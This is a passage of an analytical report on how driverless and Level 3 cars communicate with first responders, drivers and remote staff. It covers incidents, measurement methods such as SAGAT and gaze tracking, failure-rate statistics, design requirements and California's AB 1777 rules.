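Models that combine vision and language could help interpret a gesture by relating it to its surroundings, such as hoses on the road or an ambulance waiting behind. According to Tandon and colleagues, current models struggle to interpret pedestrians' moving gestures in context.

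Deciding whose directions a driverless car should follow is difficult because either mistake can be dangerous. The car could block an ambulance if it ignores someone with authority, or run a red light if it obeys a prankster. Activists exploited a similar weakness in 2023 by placing traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars to immobilise them. Programming the cars to ignore cones would prevent this, but they would then drive into closed roads.

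The balance between the two mistakes can be written as a threshold. Let *q* be the software's confidence that an officer has waved the car through a red light, *E* the harm of entering the junction wrongly and *W* the harm of waiting wrongly. Going is the better choice only if the expected harm of going, (1 − *q*) × *E*, is smaller than the expected harm of waiting, *q* × *W*. That gives:

*q* > *E* / (*E* + *W*)

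If entering wrongly is 19 times as harmful as waiting wrongly, the car should go only when it is more than 95% confident that entering is right. If an ambulance behind the car makes waiting ten times as harmful as before, the threshold falls to about 66%. Software that does not detect the emergency keeps the 95% threshold, which may be one reason cars follow traffic lights more readily than officers. Tandon and colleagues recommend that perception software report its confidence in both the gesture and the person's authority, so that the planning software can weigh them. The planning software also needs an estimate of how urgent the situation is, because urgency changes the threshold.

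A camera can easily pick out a cone, but what cones mean depends on their arrangement. A row may close a lane, while a single cone may mark a pothole. A flare is a small light on the ground, and its smoke can hide what lies beyond it. Hoses, caution tape and fallen wires are thin and easy to miss. In 2023, San Francisco officials asked for better detection of tape, cones and wires.

Digital notices can reduce how much a driverless car has to infer from the scene. The US Department of Transportation's Work Zone Data Exchange publishes lane closures and detours in machine-readable form, but only where local agencies take part. It suits planned roadworks better than sudden emergencies such as fires.

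Companies have put some of this technology on the road. Waymo (2024) lists real-time response to first responders' hand signals among the features it has developed. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, reviewed Waymo's first responder programme and found it consistent with industry standards. Just over a year later, Waymo cars sat at Guadalupe while firefighters and police waved at them. A programme review can confirm that a feature and a procedure exist, but it doesn't measure how often the feature works at a chaotic scene.

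### NHTSA's letter to developers

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless systems that the agency had identified "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. Morrison called these failures a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

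Engineers use "edge case" for a situation so unusual that a system may not be designed for it. A developer can reasonably leave very rare events to remote staff, but has to design the car itself to handle common ones. NHTSA seems right that emergencies in large cities are not edge cases. San Francisco's fire department receives about 507 calls on an average day, according to SFMTA, so a fleet that covers the whole city will regularly meet crews responding to them.

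The "clear pattern" is harder to assess because the letter gave no count of incidents, named no company and set no standard of performance. It told developers to expect to present their solutions at meetings by the end of July, and warned that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns.

The developers' proposals do not appear to be public. NHTSA announced a package of measures on 30 July, and Fischer, a lawyer who summarised it the next day, mentions no commitments from the companies. The package includes the first update of federal guidance on automated driving since 2017, with topics including remote assistance and interactions with first responders. According to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, the agency will publish draft chapters one at a time and accept comments for at least a year.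 It has also begun a three-year project with an SAE affiliate towards a national performance standard.

None of this yet requires companies to make their cars respond to a firefighter's wave. In July, Kevin Mullin, a California congressman, introduced a bill that would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how driverless vehicles support emergency crews. Fischer describes the bill as an attempt to turn the letter's informal pressure into binding law.

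### Training, crash records and a missing rate

By mid-2023, Waymo had trained 2,500 first responders to deal with its cars, including more than 900 from San Francisco's police and fire departments. Waymo now says it has trained more than 35,000 in person at over 150 agencies. It has also produced an online course with GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices.

Training firefighters to reach the remote staff and take manual control will probably help them clear a street sooner, but it does not help the car interpret a wave, and the crew still has to deal with the car. San Francisco's officials complained in 2023 that the courses did not address the problems they were having then. They also found it a burden to attend separate training for each company, with no common industry standard.

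The companies' strongest argument is their overall crash record. Waymo (2026) reports that over 270 million miles its cars cut injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians by 93%, cyclists by 86% and motorcyclists by 82%. It estimates that it has prevented 841 injury-causing crashes. If that is roughly right, driverless cars could delay some ambulances and still make a city safer overall.

Automated vehicles can have a low crash rate and still block emergency vehicles often, because a car can block an ambulance without hitting anything. The federal reporting order described in NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) covers only crashes, so it does not apply when a car merely stops in front of a fire engine. Austin has logged 248 incidents involving automated vehicles since 2023, but that total includes collisions and near misses as well as stalled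 cars, and nobody has independently verified the reports.

If San Francisco's fire department received about 500 calls a day in 2023, as it does now, the 50 reports up to early August amount to roughly one for every 2,200 calls. Crews probably did not report every case, so the true rate was likely higher. Even an accurate rate would need to be compared with the rate for human drivers, who also freeze at the sound of a siren or park in front of fire stations, but none of these sources gives one. A fair comparison would measure how often emergency vehicles encounter each kind of car, how many of those encounters lead to a blockage and how long each blockage lasts.

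California's April 2026 rules will supply some of the missing data. Companies must report any driverless car that becomes immobilised in a traffic lane, including how long it stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But the California State Assembly explains that a car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. A car that holds up ambulances for several minutes and then drives itself away on advice from remote staff would not count.

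## How communication failure is measured, compared across the cases

Firefighters can report a driverless car that blocked their engine, but nobody records the cars that moved when first waved aside, so the failure rate can't be calculated. Every case so far has a similar gap, because investigators measured only what their instruments or records happened to capture.

| Case | Who needed to tell whom what | Time available | Where the exchange broke | Measured | Not measured |
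|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southampton handovers | The person playing the car: traffic, lane and speed, to the person taking over | No limit | Most early briefings left out the road | Talk, ratings, steering | What the new driver knew; misunderstandings |
| Takeover requests | A Level 3 car: take over, and why, to its driver | Usually 5 to 20 seconds | Slow, hasty or missing responses | Takeover time, braking, sometimes gaze | Often understanding; averages omit people who never responded |
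| Tempe crash | The test car: "I can't interpret this object", to its operator | 5.6 seconds from first detection | No warning until 0.2 seconds before impact | Software labels, speed, the operator's glances | Similar errors that caused no crash |
| Wuhan outage | The company: why the car stopped and what to do, to its passengers | Up to two hours | Slow answers and promises of help that never came | A few passengers' accounts | Calls made and answered; what other passengers did |
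| San Francisco blackout | Cars: "may I cross?", and dispatchers: "move this car", both to Waymo | Minutes | Requests and calls waited in queues | Calls, stops, reported incidents, some delays | Length of stops; answer times; an ordinary day's exchanges |
| Austin shooting | Police and firefighters: "move", to the cars | Minutes, with patients waiting | Cars did not follow hand signals | Video, a timeline, staff accounts | Signals that worked; harm to patients held up |

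Only the street cases involved real danger, but nobody counted the exchanges that worked in them, so the total number of exchanges is known only for the simulator studies. The units also differ from case to case, so the blackout and a late takeover can't be ranked by severity. A common scheme still makes it possible to compare where each exchange failed.

### Five steps from message to action

Take a dispatcher who telephones a company about a car that is blocking an ambulance. The exchange has five steps:

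1. Sent: the dispatcher makes the call.
2. Received: an agent picks up.
3. Understood: the agent knows which car it is and where it has to go.
4. Answered: the agent tells the dispatcher what will happen.
5. Acted on in time: the car moves before the delay does harm.

The Tempe car failed at the first step, the 53-minute call failed at the second, and the request to move the car that was in the ambulance's way failed at the fifth. A takeover request goes through the same steps, although a driver often answers by acting. The fourth step is skipped when an exchange needs no separate reply.

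The chance that the whole exchange succeeds is the product of the chances at each step:

P(success) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

Each *p* is the chance that an exchange passes that step, given that it has passed all the earlier ones. For example, *p*₃ is the share of received messages that the receiver understands.

Suppose each of the five steps succeeds 98% of the time. The whole exchange then succeeds about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). If an emergency cuts the success rate of two steps to 80% and leaves the other three unchanged, the exchange succeeds about 60% of the time (0.98³ × 0.80²). Failures rise from about one in ten to about four in ten.

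A single step at 65% would also bring the total down to 60%. An engineer who knows only the total can't tell whether to hire more agents or reword the message, so each step needs its own measure. Researchers also can't fill in the formula with rates from unrelated studies. Drivers who were already watching the road probably understand a request more often than drivers who had to look up from a book, so a value of *p*₃ measured with alert drivers would be too high for distracted ones.

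The formula covers one attempt. If 60% of attempts succeed and there is time for a second, the success rate rises to 84% (1 − 0.4²), assuming the second attempt has the same chance as the first. That assumption may hold for a driver who misses a chime and then gets a louder one, but it is unlikely to hold for a dispatcher who calls an understaffed line again and joins the same queue.

### Sent and received: logs and gaze

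Logs are the obvious way to measure whether a message was sent and received. A car's computer can record when it issued a takeover request, and a telephone system can record when an agent picked up. But a log has no entry for a message that should have been sent and wasn't. In Tempe, investigators compared the software's records with the woman's actual path only because she had died, and that comparison revealed the missing warnings.

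Delivery is also a weaker measure than receipt, because a message can be delivered without being received. A log would list the city's two messages about the fire near Grant Avenue as successes, although a Waymo car still blocked the street.

Response times combine several steps in one figure, so a fast wrong answer looks like a success. In Austin in January 2026, a remote employee gave a wrong answer about a school bus. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) quotes the question: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" However quickly the employee answered, only a check against the video would reveal the failure. Companies that publish response times should therefore also publish the share of answers that were right.

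For a driver, receiving a message means noticing it, and eye-tracking gives the best evidence of that. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies from medicine, aviation, driving and other fields. It found that eye-tracking captures what people perceive but not how they interpret it. Eye-tracking also works less well in changing light and is awkward for people who wear glasses. A glance in the right direction can be misleading too. The BlueCruise camera, for example, could not distinguish a driver looking at a phone from one looking at the road behind it.

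How drivers spread their gaze may reveal a little more. *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers' Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness* (Ding, Murzello et al., 2024) compared drivers' eye movements in a simulated Level 3 takeover with their scores on an awareness test. Drivers who divided their attention among more areas scored higher, but the relationship was linear only after they had perceived the hazard. Before then, when a warning would help most, gaze was a poor measure of their awareness.

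### Understood: stopping the simulator to ask

Researchers can test understanding directly by asking questions. Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which dates from 1988, is the best-known way to do it. The researcher stops the simulator at a moment the driver can't predict, blanks the screens and asks about the situation. The questions cover the three levels of situation awareness. For a driver approaching a closed lane, they might be:

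- Perception: which lanes had other vehicles in them?
- Comprehension: which lane is closed?
- Projection: where will the van on your left be in five seconds?

The researcher compares each answer with the simulator's record and calculates the share of correct answers, preferably for each level separately, because drivers with the same total score can need different messages. For example, two drivers might both get four out of six, one because he missed the van and the other because she saw everything but did not foresee that the van would merge.

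*Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* describes an experiment that used two questions for each level, six in all, in takeover scenarios. Six questions give only a rough score for any one driver. A driver who knows the answers to 80% of all the questions a researcher might ask will get at least four of the six right about 90% of the time, a score of 67% to 100%. Researchers therefore need several freezes or many drivers. Moens and colleagues advise at least two or three freezes per scenario, at random times three to six minutes apart, with none in the first three minutes.

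That advice is hard to follow in an emergency that lasts seven seconds. Even one freeze interrupts the event, so the researcher never learns what the driver would have done next. Researchers can instead split the drivers at random, stop the simulator just after the takeover request to question half of them, and let the others drive on. The answers from the stopped drivers then indicate what the others probably knew.

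Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected the difference in awareness that the researchers expected 85.5% of the time, according to Moens and colleagues. The figure rose to 94% for the 64 studies that used the method as intended. Both figures are probably too high, because a study counts in SAGAT's favour only when theory and result agree, and studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. The supporting evidence also comes from Endsley's own reviews, such as *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021). Those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different teams, which eases the concern about independence.

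De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, raise six objections to SAGAT, which freezes a task and blanks the screen to question people about it. The most serious for driving is that SAGAT tests memory. They cite an experiment in which people forgot details of a traffic scene during the 14 seconds it took to report them. Skilled drivers also respond to some things without being able to describe them. Blanking the screen removes the mirrors and displays that people rely on to hold information, so a driver who would have checked a mirror gets no credit for it.

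De Winter and colleagues propose measuring gaze instead of pausing a task to test what people have noticed. They asked 86 people to watch six dials for about ten minutes and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank, and the participants wrote down the state of the dials. People who looked at the right dial at the right moment also did better at the task (*r* = 0.78), while scores on the written answers correlated only weakly with performance.

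The result favours gaze partly because the task consisted mostly of looking. Nobody can report that a pointer has crossed a line without looking at it. De Winter and colleagues make a similar criticism of studies that check SAGAT against tests of hazard anticipation, because the two measures are nearly the same. In a takeover, the driver also has to work out what the stopped lorry means, and gaze data provide much less information about that.

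Other methods avoid the freeze but have drawbacks. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) times people's answers to questions asked while they work. It detected expected differences only 64% of the time, and it harmed performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies, according to Moens and colleagues. None of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for this effect found it. A freeze is impossible on real roads, so the drivers in *Measuring Driver Perception* crossed a junction and parked before being tested on what they had noticed. This was safe but made the test depend even more on memory.

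Questionnaires are easy to run, but they mostly reflect confidence. Moens and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own awareness usually don't correlate significantly with what they can report when questioned. People who have just performed well may also rate their awareness too highly, which weakens the self-ratings in the Guangzhou experiment.

A good awareness score doesn't guarantee good driving. Bakdash (2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual effects was −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer analysis of 87 studies, reports a moderate positive association. Both findings are consistent with awareness helping, but neither shows that a warning prevents crashes if it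 raises awareness scores.

When the receiver is a car, the software records what it detected. Engineers can in principle use that record, rather than questions, to check whether the software labelled a firefighter's wave as an instruction to reverse. The public has no such record for the Austin case.

### Answered: read-back accuracy and workload

If the receiver repeats the message, researchers can count how many items come back correctly. A simple percentage weights all items equally, so a driver who repeats five of six items correctly scores 83% whether the mistake concerns the fuel level or the closed lane. Researchers would do better to score the safety-critical items separately, and to record whether the sender noticed each error and how long the correction took. If emergency calls are recorded, a reviewer could check whether the agent repeated the car's location before promising to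 move it. Read-back accuracy still can't show whether the receiver understood the words.

Workload scales help to explain failures. On the most common, NASA-TLX, people rate aspects of a task such as its mental demand. They give the ratings after the event, and the ratings depend on memory and honest self-assessment, as Liang and colleagues note in their comparison of measures. A driver may also report an easy drive because he never noticed the hazard. Researchers can record heart rate and other bodily signals continuously, but the sensors may distract the driver and the signals are hard to interpret. Giving drivers an extra task to measure their spare attention adds to the workload that researchers want to measure. Liang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of measure, which seems right as long as researchers choose the main one in advance, so that they can't pick whichever gave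 the best result.

### Acted on in time: control, delay and harm

Researchers judge a takeover by how the car moves afterwards, but they haven't agreed on which indicators to use. Liang and colleagues found 38, and they warn that the lack of a common standard can lead to opposite conclusions. One popular indicator is the minimum time to collision, which is the lowest value reached by the gap to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres from a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of three seconds. Some researchers treat a longer minimum as a sign of a better takeover. Others object that a driver can achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and, on a busy motorway, may endanger the car behind.

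Outside the simulator, delay is easier to record than harm. To measure the effect of a failed exchange, an investigator has to estimate what would have happened without it. For the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late in the blackout, the investigator could compare its journey time with those of other ambulances on the same streets that evening to work out how much of the delay to attribute to the Waymo car. The investigator could then use the patient's outcome to judge whether that part of the delay did harm.

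### Averages, miles, busy record-keepers and safe simulators

Even accurate averages can mislead. The dispatchers' 31 calls to Waymo during the blackout averaged five minutes, but one took 53. Averages that combine ordinary days with emergencies are even more misleading. In the earlier illustration, exchanges succeeded 90.4% of the time on ordinary days and 60.2% in emergencies. If one exchange in 100 takes place in an emergency, overall success is 90.1%, so a company that tracked only this figure would see little sign of the lower rate in emergencies. It is better to publish the slowest 5% of response times and the share of attempts that got no response.

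A fleet's failure rate per mile can fall even when its cars have not improved. A fleet that drives a million miles, meets 100 emergency scenes and obstructs crews at 20 of them has one obstruction per 50,000 miles, or one for every five emergencies. If the company then adds a million miles in quiet suburbs and meets no further emergencies, the rate per mile halves, but the rate per emergency is still one in five. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, points out that the chance of a catastrophic failure per mile typically changes with driving conditions, so an assessment has to model the conditions separately. Communication failures should be counted per attempt, such as a takeover request, call or wave, or at least per emergency.

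Emergencies also make records less complete, because busy people report less. SFMTA counted 42 incidents on the day of the blackout, and 32 of them came from calls to 311, the city's non-emergency line. The total therefore depended heavily on residents who had the time and a working phone. Transit controllers heard of more blocked vehicles than they wrote down. The counts for each channel add up to 45, presumably because some incidents were reported through two channels. If so, the channels overlapped very little. This often means that many incidents were not reported through any channel, but the overlap could also be small because bus drivers and residents notice different things.

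It is tempting to set the 42 incidents beside Waymo's 1,593 stoppage events and conclude that the city missed 97% of the failures. The two counts have different units:

| | City's 42 incidents | Waymo's 1,593 stoppage events |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one | A problem at a known location, however many cars or callers | One stop of one car for at least two minutes |
| Companies | Any | Waymo |
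| Area | The whole city | The area without power |
| Hours | 2 pm to midnight | Noon to 11 pm |
| Who notices | Residents and city staff | The company's computers |

Three cars that each stop twice at the same junction produce six stoppage events but at most one incident. A car that stops for two minutes on an empty street produces an event that nobody would report. Finding the true share of missed incidents would require matching Waymo's list of stoppages with the city's list of incidents by time and place, and the city doesn't have Waymo's list.

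Simulators solve the problem of getting records, but they remove the danger. In one of the reviews that Moens and colleagues examined, only 12% of studies took place in real-life settings. Another review found that drivers reacted faster in naturalistic studies than in simulations, so simulations may overestimate reaction times. They may also underestimate how much people neglect when they are afraid. The lack of danger matters less for some steps. In a joint exercise with a driverless car company, a dispatcher would wait on hold just as long as in a real emergency with the same number of calls, so an exercise can be a realistic test of whether anyone answers.

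### How much evidence rare failures need

Suppose a company's cars meet 300 comparable emergencies without a failed exchange. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A record of 300 emergencies without a communication failure shows only that the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. When there are no failures, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of emergencies, so a company would need about 3,000 emergencies without a failure to lower it to 0.1%. A single failure in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

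The emergencies also have to be independent. Three hundred cars waiting for answers during the same blackout share a cause and a queue, so they count as little more than one test of the company's staffing. No city will have 300 major blackouts, so most of the evidence about events on that scale has to come from exercises and computer models, with real events used to check the models.

The frequency claim compares two failure rates, so a record without failures is not enough to test it. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 1,140 routine exchanges and the same number in emergencies. A rise from 10% to 40%, as in the illustration, would need only about 30 of each. If emergencies disrupted communication that much, quite small studies could show it, provided they counted failures in both routine exchanges and emergencies.

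### Combined risk models

Engineers in nuclear power have long used human reliability analysis to estimate how often control-room operators make mistakes, based on factors such as workload, experience and the time available. *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to Level 3 cars by treating the driver and the software as a team. Both take in information, decide and act, and the researchers look for matching factors on each side. For example, a driver's limited attention corresponds to the way a car's computer divides its processing power among tasks.

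Such models are often Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each factor has a probability that depends on the factors feeding into it. The five-step chain is a very simple network. A fuller one would add causes that affect several steps at once, such as an overloaded control centre, which makes agents slower to answer and more likely to misunderstand.

A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested a network of this kind in a driving simulator. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment. The car followed another vehicle at a safe distance, then began to tailgate without announcing it. In half the drives, the message "Warning: Please Brake" appeared when a collision was less than five seconds away. Each participant drove with and without the warning, in light and heavy traffic.

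Drivers who got a timely warning had a 6% probability of collision, compared with up to 52% for those who didn't, according to UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*. This is unusually direct evidence of how much a message helps at the first step of the scheme. Heavy traffic raised drivers' mental workload and often outweighed the benefit of the warnings.

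The figures probably don't carry over to ordinary owners. The participants had practised responding to the same warning minutes earlier, and then met the same fault in all four drives. After the researchers removed invalid runs, 50 of the 72 participants remained, all aged between 19 and 39. UC Davis doesn't specify which group its collision rates come from. The network captured how the factors relate to one another, but it doesn't yet predict the probability of a collision from them.

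Modellers use expert opinion where data are lacking. In *A human reliability analysis method based on STPA-IDAC and BN-SLIM*, Liao, Qiao and colleagues (2025) built a model of Level 3 takeovers from expert opinion and empirical data. They then assumed that an error had occurred and looked for the factors whose estimates shifted most. This is a sensible way to decide what to study first. But if experts underestimate how often drivers ignore a takeover request, the model will too, and its output will look just as precise.

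The analysis of remote staff is the least developed part of this work. *Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) lists factors that may affect them, including connection delay, the number of vehicles per person and conflicts when several staff deal with several cars. Estimating probabilities from this list would require data on request and answer times, which companies do not share. A dissertation from the same university, *Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving Systems*, covers driver assistance, Level 3 takeovers and remote supervision with one method, but its experiments tested only the takeovers. *Automated Vehicle Safety* (Correa Jullian, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to heavy vehicles to derive measures for safety drivers and remote operators.

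### Which measures can test the three claims

| Measure | Frequency claim | Harm claim | Repair claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of messages and answers | Yes, with every attempt on both kinds of day | No | Yes, if they show when someone noticed the failure |
| Gaze and awareness probes | Partly, in simulators | No | Partly; gaze shows whether drivers check |
| Read-back accuracy | Yes, for spoken messages | No | Yes, with the time each correction took |
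| Workload scales | No, but they may explain a rise | No | No |
| Quality of control | Partly; poor steering has other causes | Partly, through near misses | Partly, through the time left to correct |
| Delay and injury | No | Yes, against similar routine failures | No |

The repair claim has the best evidence, because experiments that varied the time budget measured how much time and care drivers had left. They compared urgent and less urgent takeovers in the same simulator, which is a fair way to compare the quality of responses. Few of these experiments counted misunderstandings, so they don't give a baseline for how often communication fails. The Tempe, Wuhan and Austin cases have no baseline at all.

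The six incidents that SFMTA found for the previous Saturday are a partial baseline for the 42 during the blackout. The blackout count is seven times as high, but with such small numbers, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 20 because of chance alone. Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes the incidents were independent. One Saturday is also too little data to show how much ordinary Saturdays vary.

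Fire department records allow a rough comparison of obstructions per emergency call. The department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 am on the day of the blackout, and its dispatch records show that Waymo's cars got in the way on three of them, or one in 267. The written reports from 2023 came to roughly one in 2,200 calls. The rate during the blackout was about eight times as high, which gives some support to the frequency claim. But three incidents are very few, the fleets had changed in two years, and the department compiled the two sets of records differently. Both sets also count obstructions, which can happen without any failure of communication.

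Koopman's slides on the Austin school bus show three human-driven vehicles passing it too, so baselines should include human drivers.

The easiest missing baseline to obtain is probably how long dispatchers spend on hold on ordinary days. The city's telephone records and Waymo's should both contain it. Comparing a few months of those records with the 31 calls from the blackout would show whether the line fails mainly in emergencies or is slow all year round.

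## Design requirements for automated vehicles and what the law now demands

Engineers and regulators can fix the documented failures without waiting for better baselines. The cases point to eight requirements, though not all of them apply to every vehicle, since a driverless taxi has no driver to warn and a private car usually has no remote staff who could be overloaded.

### Messages that people can act on

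A Level 3 car should allow enough time for slow drivers. Based on Körber and colleagues' data, an estimated 1% of younger drivers in heavy traffic need more than seven seconds just to make their first input, and they still have to avoid the obstacle. A carmaker could test its time budget by surprising several hundred drivers of all ages with their first takeover request. Anyone who hadn't regained stable control before the car reached its limit would count as a failure, including people who never responded. If 300 drivers all succeeded, the true failure rate would probably be below 1%. The main drawback of a longer time budget is that it limits speed. To give ten seconds' notice, a car has to detect an obstacle 333 metres ahead at 120 km/h, but only 167 metres ahead at 60 km/h. A carmaker with shorter-range sensors would therefore have to limit the feature to slower traffic.

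The car should also warn the operator early when its software is unsure what it has detected. In Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of the woman for more than four seconds, but it didn't alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact. Engineers can replay recordings of hazards that their software misread and count how many it would have flagged at least three seconds before impact. They also need to count false warnings per hour of ordinary driving. A more sensitive warning flags more hazards in time but also produces more false warnings, so engineers need to set targets for both in advance.

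False alarms are the main drawback of having a vehicle warn people when it is unsure, but warnings about limits known in advance avoid this problem. For example, a dashboard symbol that lit up above 65 mph to show that Ford's BlueCruise may no longer slow for stationary cars would never be a false alarm.

Messages should begin with the most urgent information, usually the action to take. The spoken request that Forster and colleagues tested gave the reason, an unclear lane, before it asked the driver to take over. When time is short, "take over" has to come first. Designers can test this easily by playing people only the first two seconds of a message and asking what they would do. However, people may hesitate to obey an instruction given without a reason. Passengers who hear "stay in the car" while traffic passes on both sides will want to know why, so the reason should follow at once.

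The parties should also confirm that they have understood each other, at least on whatever would be most dangerous to get wrong. The Southampton drivers disliked repeating a whole checklist, but an agent on an emergency call could repeat just the car's location and where it has to go. Trainers can test this by planting errors in drills, such as showing the agent the wrong car, and counting how many are caught before any vehicle moves. Confirmation takes time, and a spoken correction is too slow for an urgent takeover, so there the car has to rely on quicker signs, such as the driver watching the road and steering firmly.

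### When nobody answers

A car that requests help needs a safe fallback that doesn't depend on a reply. During the blackout, Waymo's cars blocked streets while waiting at dark junctions for confirmation. Companies can test the fallback by withholding replies, or cutting the connection, in every situation where the software normally requests help. They would record where the car ends up and whether a fire engine could get past.

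The right fallback depends on the situation. After a collision that might involve a person, as in the Cruise case, the car should stay still, but a car that has only lost its connection should clear the junction before it stops. A company would need backup equipment and would lose some service, since it would have to keep its cars away from places where they have no safe fallback.

Remote staffing should match the number of cars that could need help at the same time. If *N* cars each send one request at once and staff can clear *c* requests a minute, the last car waits *N*/*c* minutes. To keep that wait within *W* minutes, the company needs:

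*N* ≤ *c* × *W*

If 70 staff each clear one request a minute and the longest acceptable wait is two minutes, they can handle 140 simultaneous requests. Waymo had 829 cars in the blackout area, so about one in six could request help at once without exceeding that limit. If all of them did, the last would wait nearly 12 minutes. A company could test its staffing with an unannounced drill that sends simulated requests from every car in a city. To pass, it would have to pay for staff who are idle on most days, run fewer cars or write software that sends fewer requests.

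People at the scene should be able to direct the car or move it themselves. Hand signals alone failed in Austin. A realistic test would ask officers who have never dealt with the car to move it ten metres in a mock emergency at night, with sirens on. Testers would time gestures, the voice link and the car's own controls separately. The drawback is that a thief or prankster may be able to use the same methods.

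Finally, companies should record every exchange, including unanswered attempts. The log should show when each message was sent, received and answered, and when the car moved. Without this log, nobody can calculate a failure rate for the Wuhan riders' calls or the Austin officers' signals. An auditor could test a log by picking 100 calls at random from a city's telephone records and checking whether each appears in the company's log with the same times. Storage is cheap, but companies would need strict limits on who can hear the recordings, which would include frightened passengers and injured people.

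### AB 1777 and California's rules

California's legislature passed AB 1777 in 2024, after San Francisco's public safety officials complained about driverless cars. The part of the law on communication with emergency crews, reproduced in FindLaw (2025), covers companies whose vehicles run with no human operator on board. On 28 April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted two sets of detailed rules that build on the law. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers test vehicles, and California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025, the year it was first proposed) covers commercial services.

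Together, the law and the rules impose these duties on driverless taxi companies:

- Telephone line: the company must run a dedicated line for emergency officials whenever its cars are on public roads. A person who knows the situation of the cars must pick up within 30 seconds.
- Voice link: an official standing near a car must be able to talk to remote staff through it, also within 30 seconds of asking.
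- Control: remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- Override: if the car has a system that lets someone on the spot take control, police and firefighters must have access to it, and the company must train them to use it.
- Geofencing: within two minutes of a message from an emergency official, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

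The override duty has a large exception, because a company doesn't have to fit an override. A taxi without a steering wheel can comply if remote staff can move it. Heavy trucks are exempt from the voice link and override duties but still need the telephone line.

The rules also require a first responder plan with instructions that include how to tell whether the software is driving, how to disconnect the power and how to get passengers out. Companies must review the plan at least once a year. Those that test driverless cars must certify that their software is designed to detect and respond to emergency vehicles and first responders. No rule sets a pass rate for hand signals, so a company could truthfully certify its design even if its cars fail to respond when a firefighter waves at them.

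California requires remote staff to have training, certification for each type of request and a valid driving licence. The department has confirmed that a foreign licence counts, according to the California State Assembly. A company must also describe how it determines the number of staff it needs at any given time, but the rules set no minimum and require no surge test.

The rules protect passengers less than emergency crews. A driverless taxi must let passengers talk to remote staff if a failure endangers them or stops the car from working, and the company must use a backup communications network to monitor the link. But the rules set no deadline for answering a passenger, so a company could leave someone waiting as long as the riders in Wuhan did without breaking a time limit.

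### How far a two-minute order reaches

A geofence is a virtual boundary around an area. The law lets officials send a geofencing message by any commonly available method and define the area with as little as a street address or a junction. The system is opt-in, according to the office of the assemblymember who wrote the bill (Office of Assemblymember Ting, 2024). An agency must first notify the company that it wants to use the system, and the company then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to explain how. A city therefore can't rely on geofencing in an earthquake unless it has completed this process beforehand.

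California Assembly Transportation Committee's *AB 1777* summarises an earlier draft of the bill, which required officials to notify companies when an emergency was over. The final law has officials set a duration at the start and extend it if necessary. That seems better, because a busy dispatcher may forget to send a second message.

California's rules require a company only to direct its cars, within two minutes, to leave or stay out of an emergency area. A company could therefore comply even if its car is trapped between two fire engines. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department deliberately narrowed its definition after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law. The press release that announced the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), states a stricter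 requirement, that any car already inside the area "must exit" and no others may enter.

Two minutes is also long enough for a car averaging 25 km/h to travel 833 metres. Austin's officials want cars kept about 1,000 feet (305 metres) from a major emergency, a distance that car could cover in 44 seconds. To be sure of keeping cars that far away, officials would have to draw the boundary about 1.1 kilometres out, which would close nearly 14 times the area. If companies passed the order on automatically within ten seconds, a boundary 70 metres beyond the 305 would be enough.

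Even so, a geofence might have prevented the blockage on Nueces Street. The Waymo car stopped there about eight minutes after the first 911 call, so officials would have had about six minutes to assess the shooting and send a message, leaving the company two minutes to respond.

### Reports of immobilised cars

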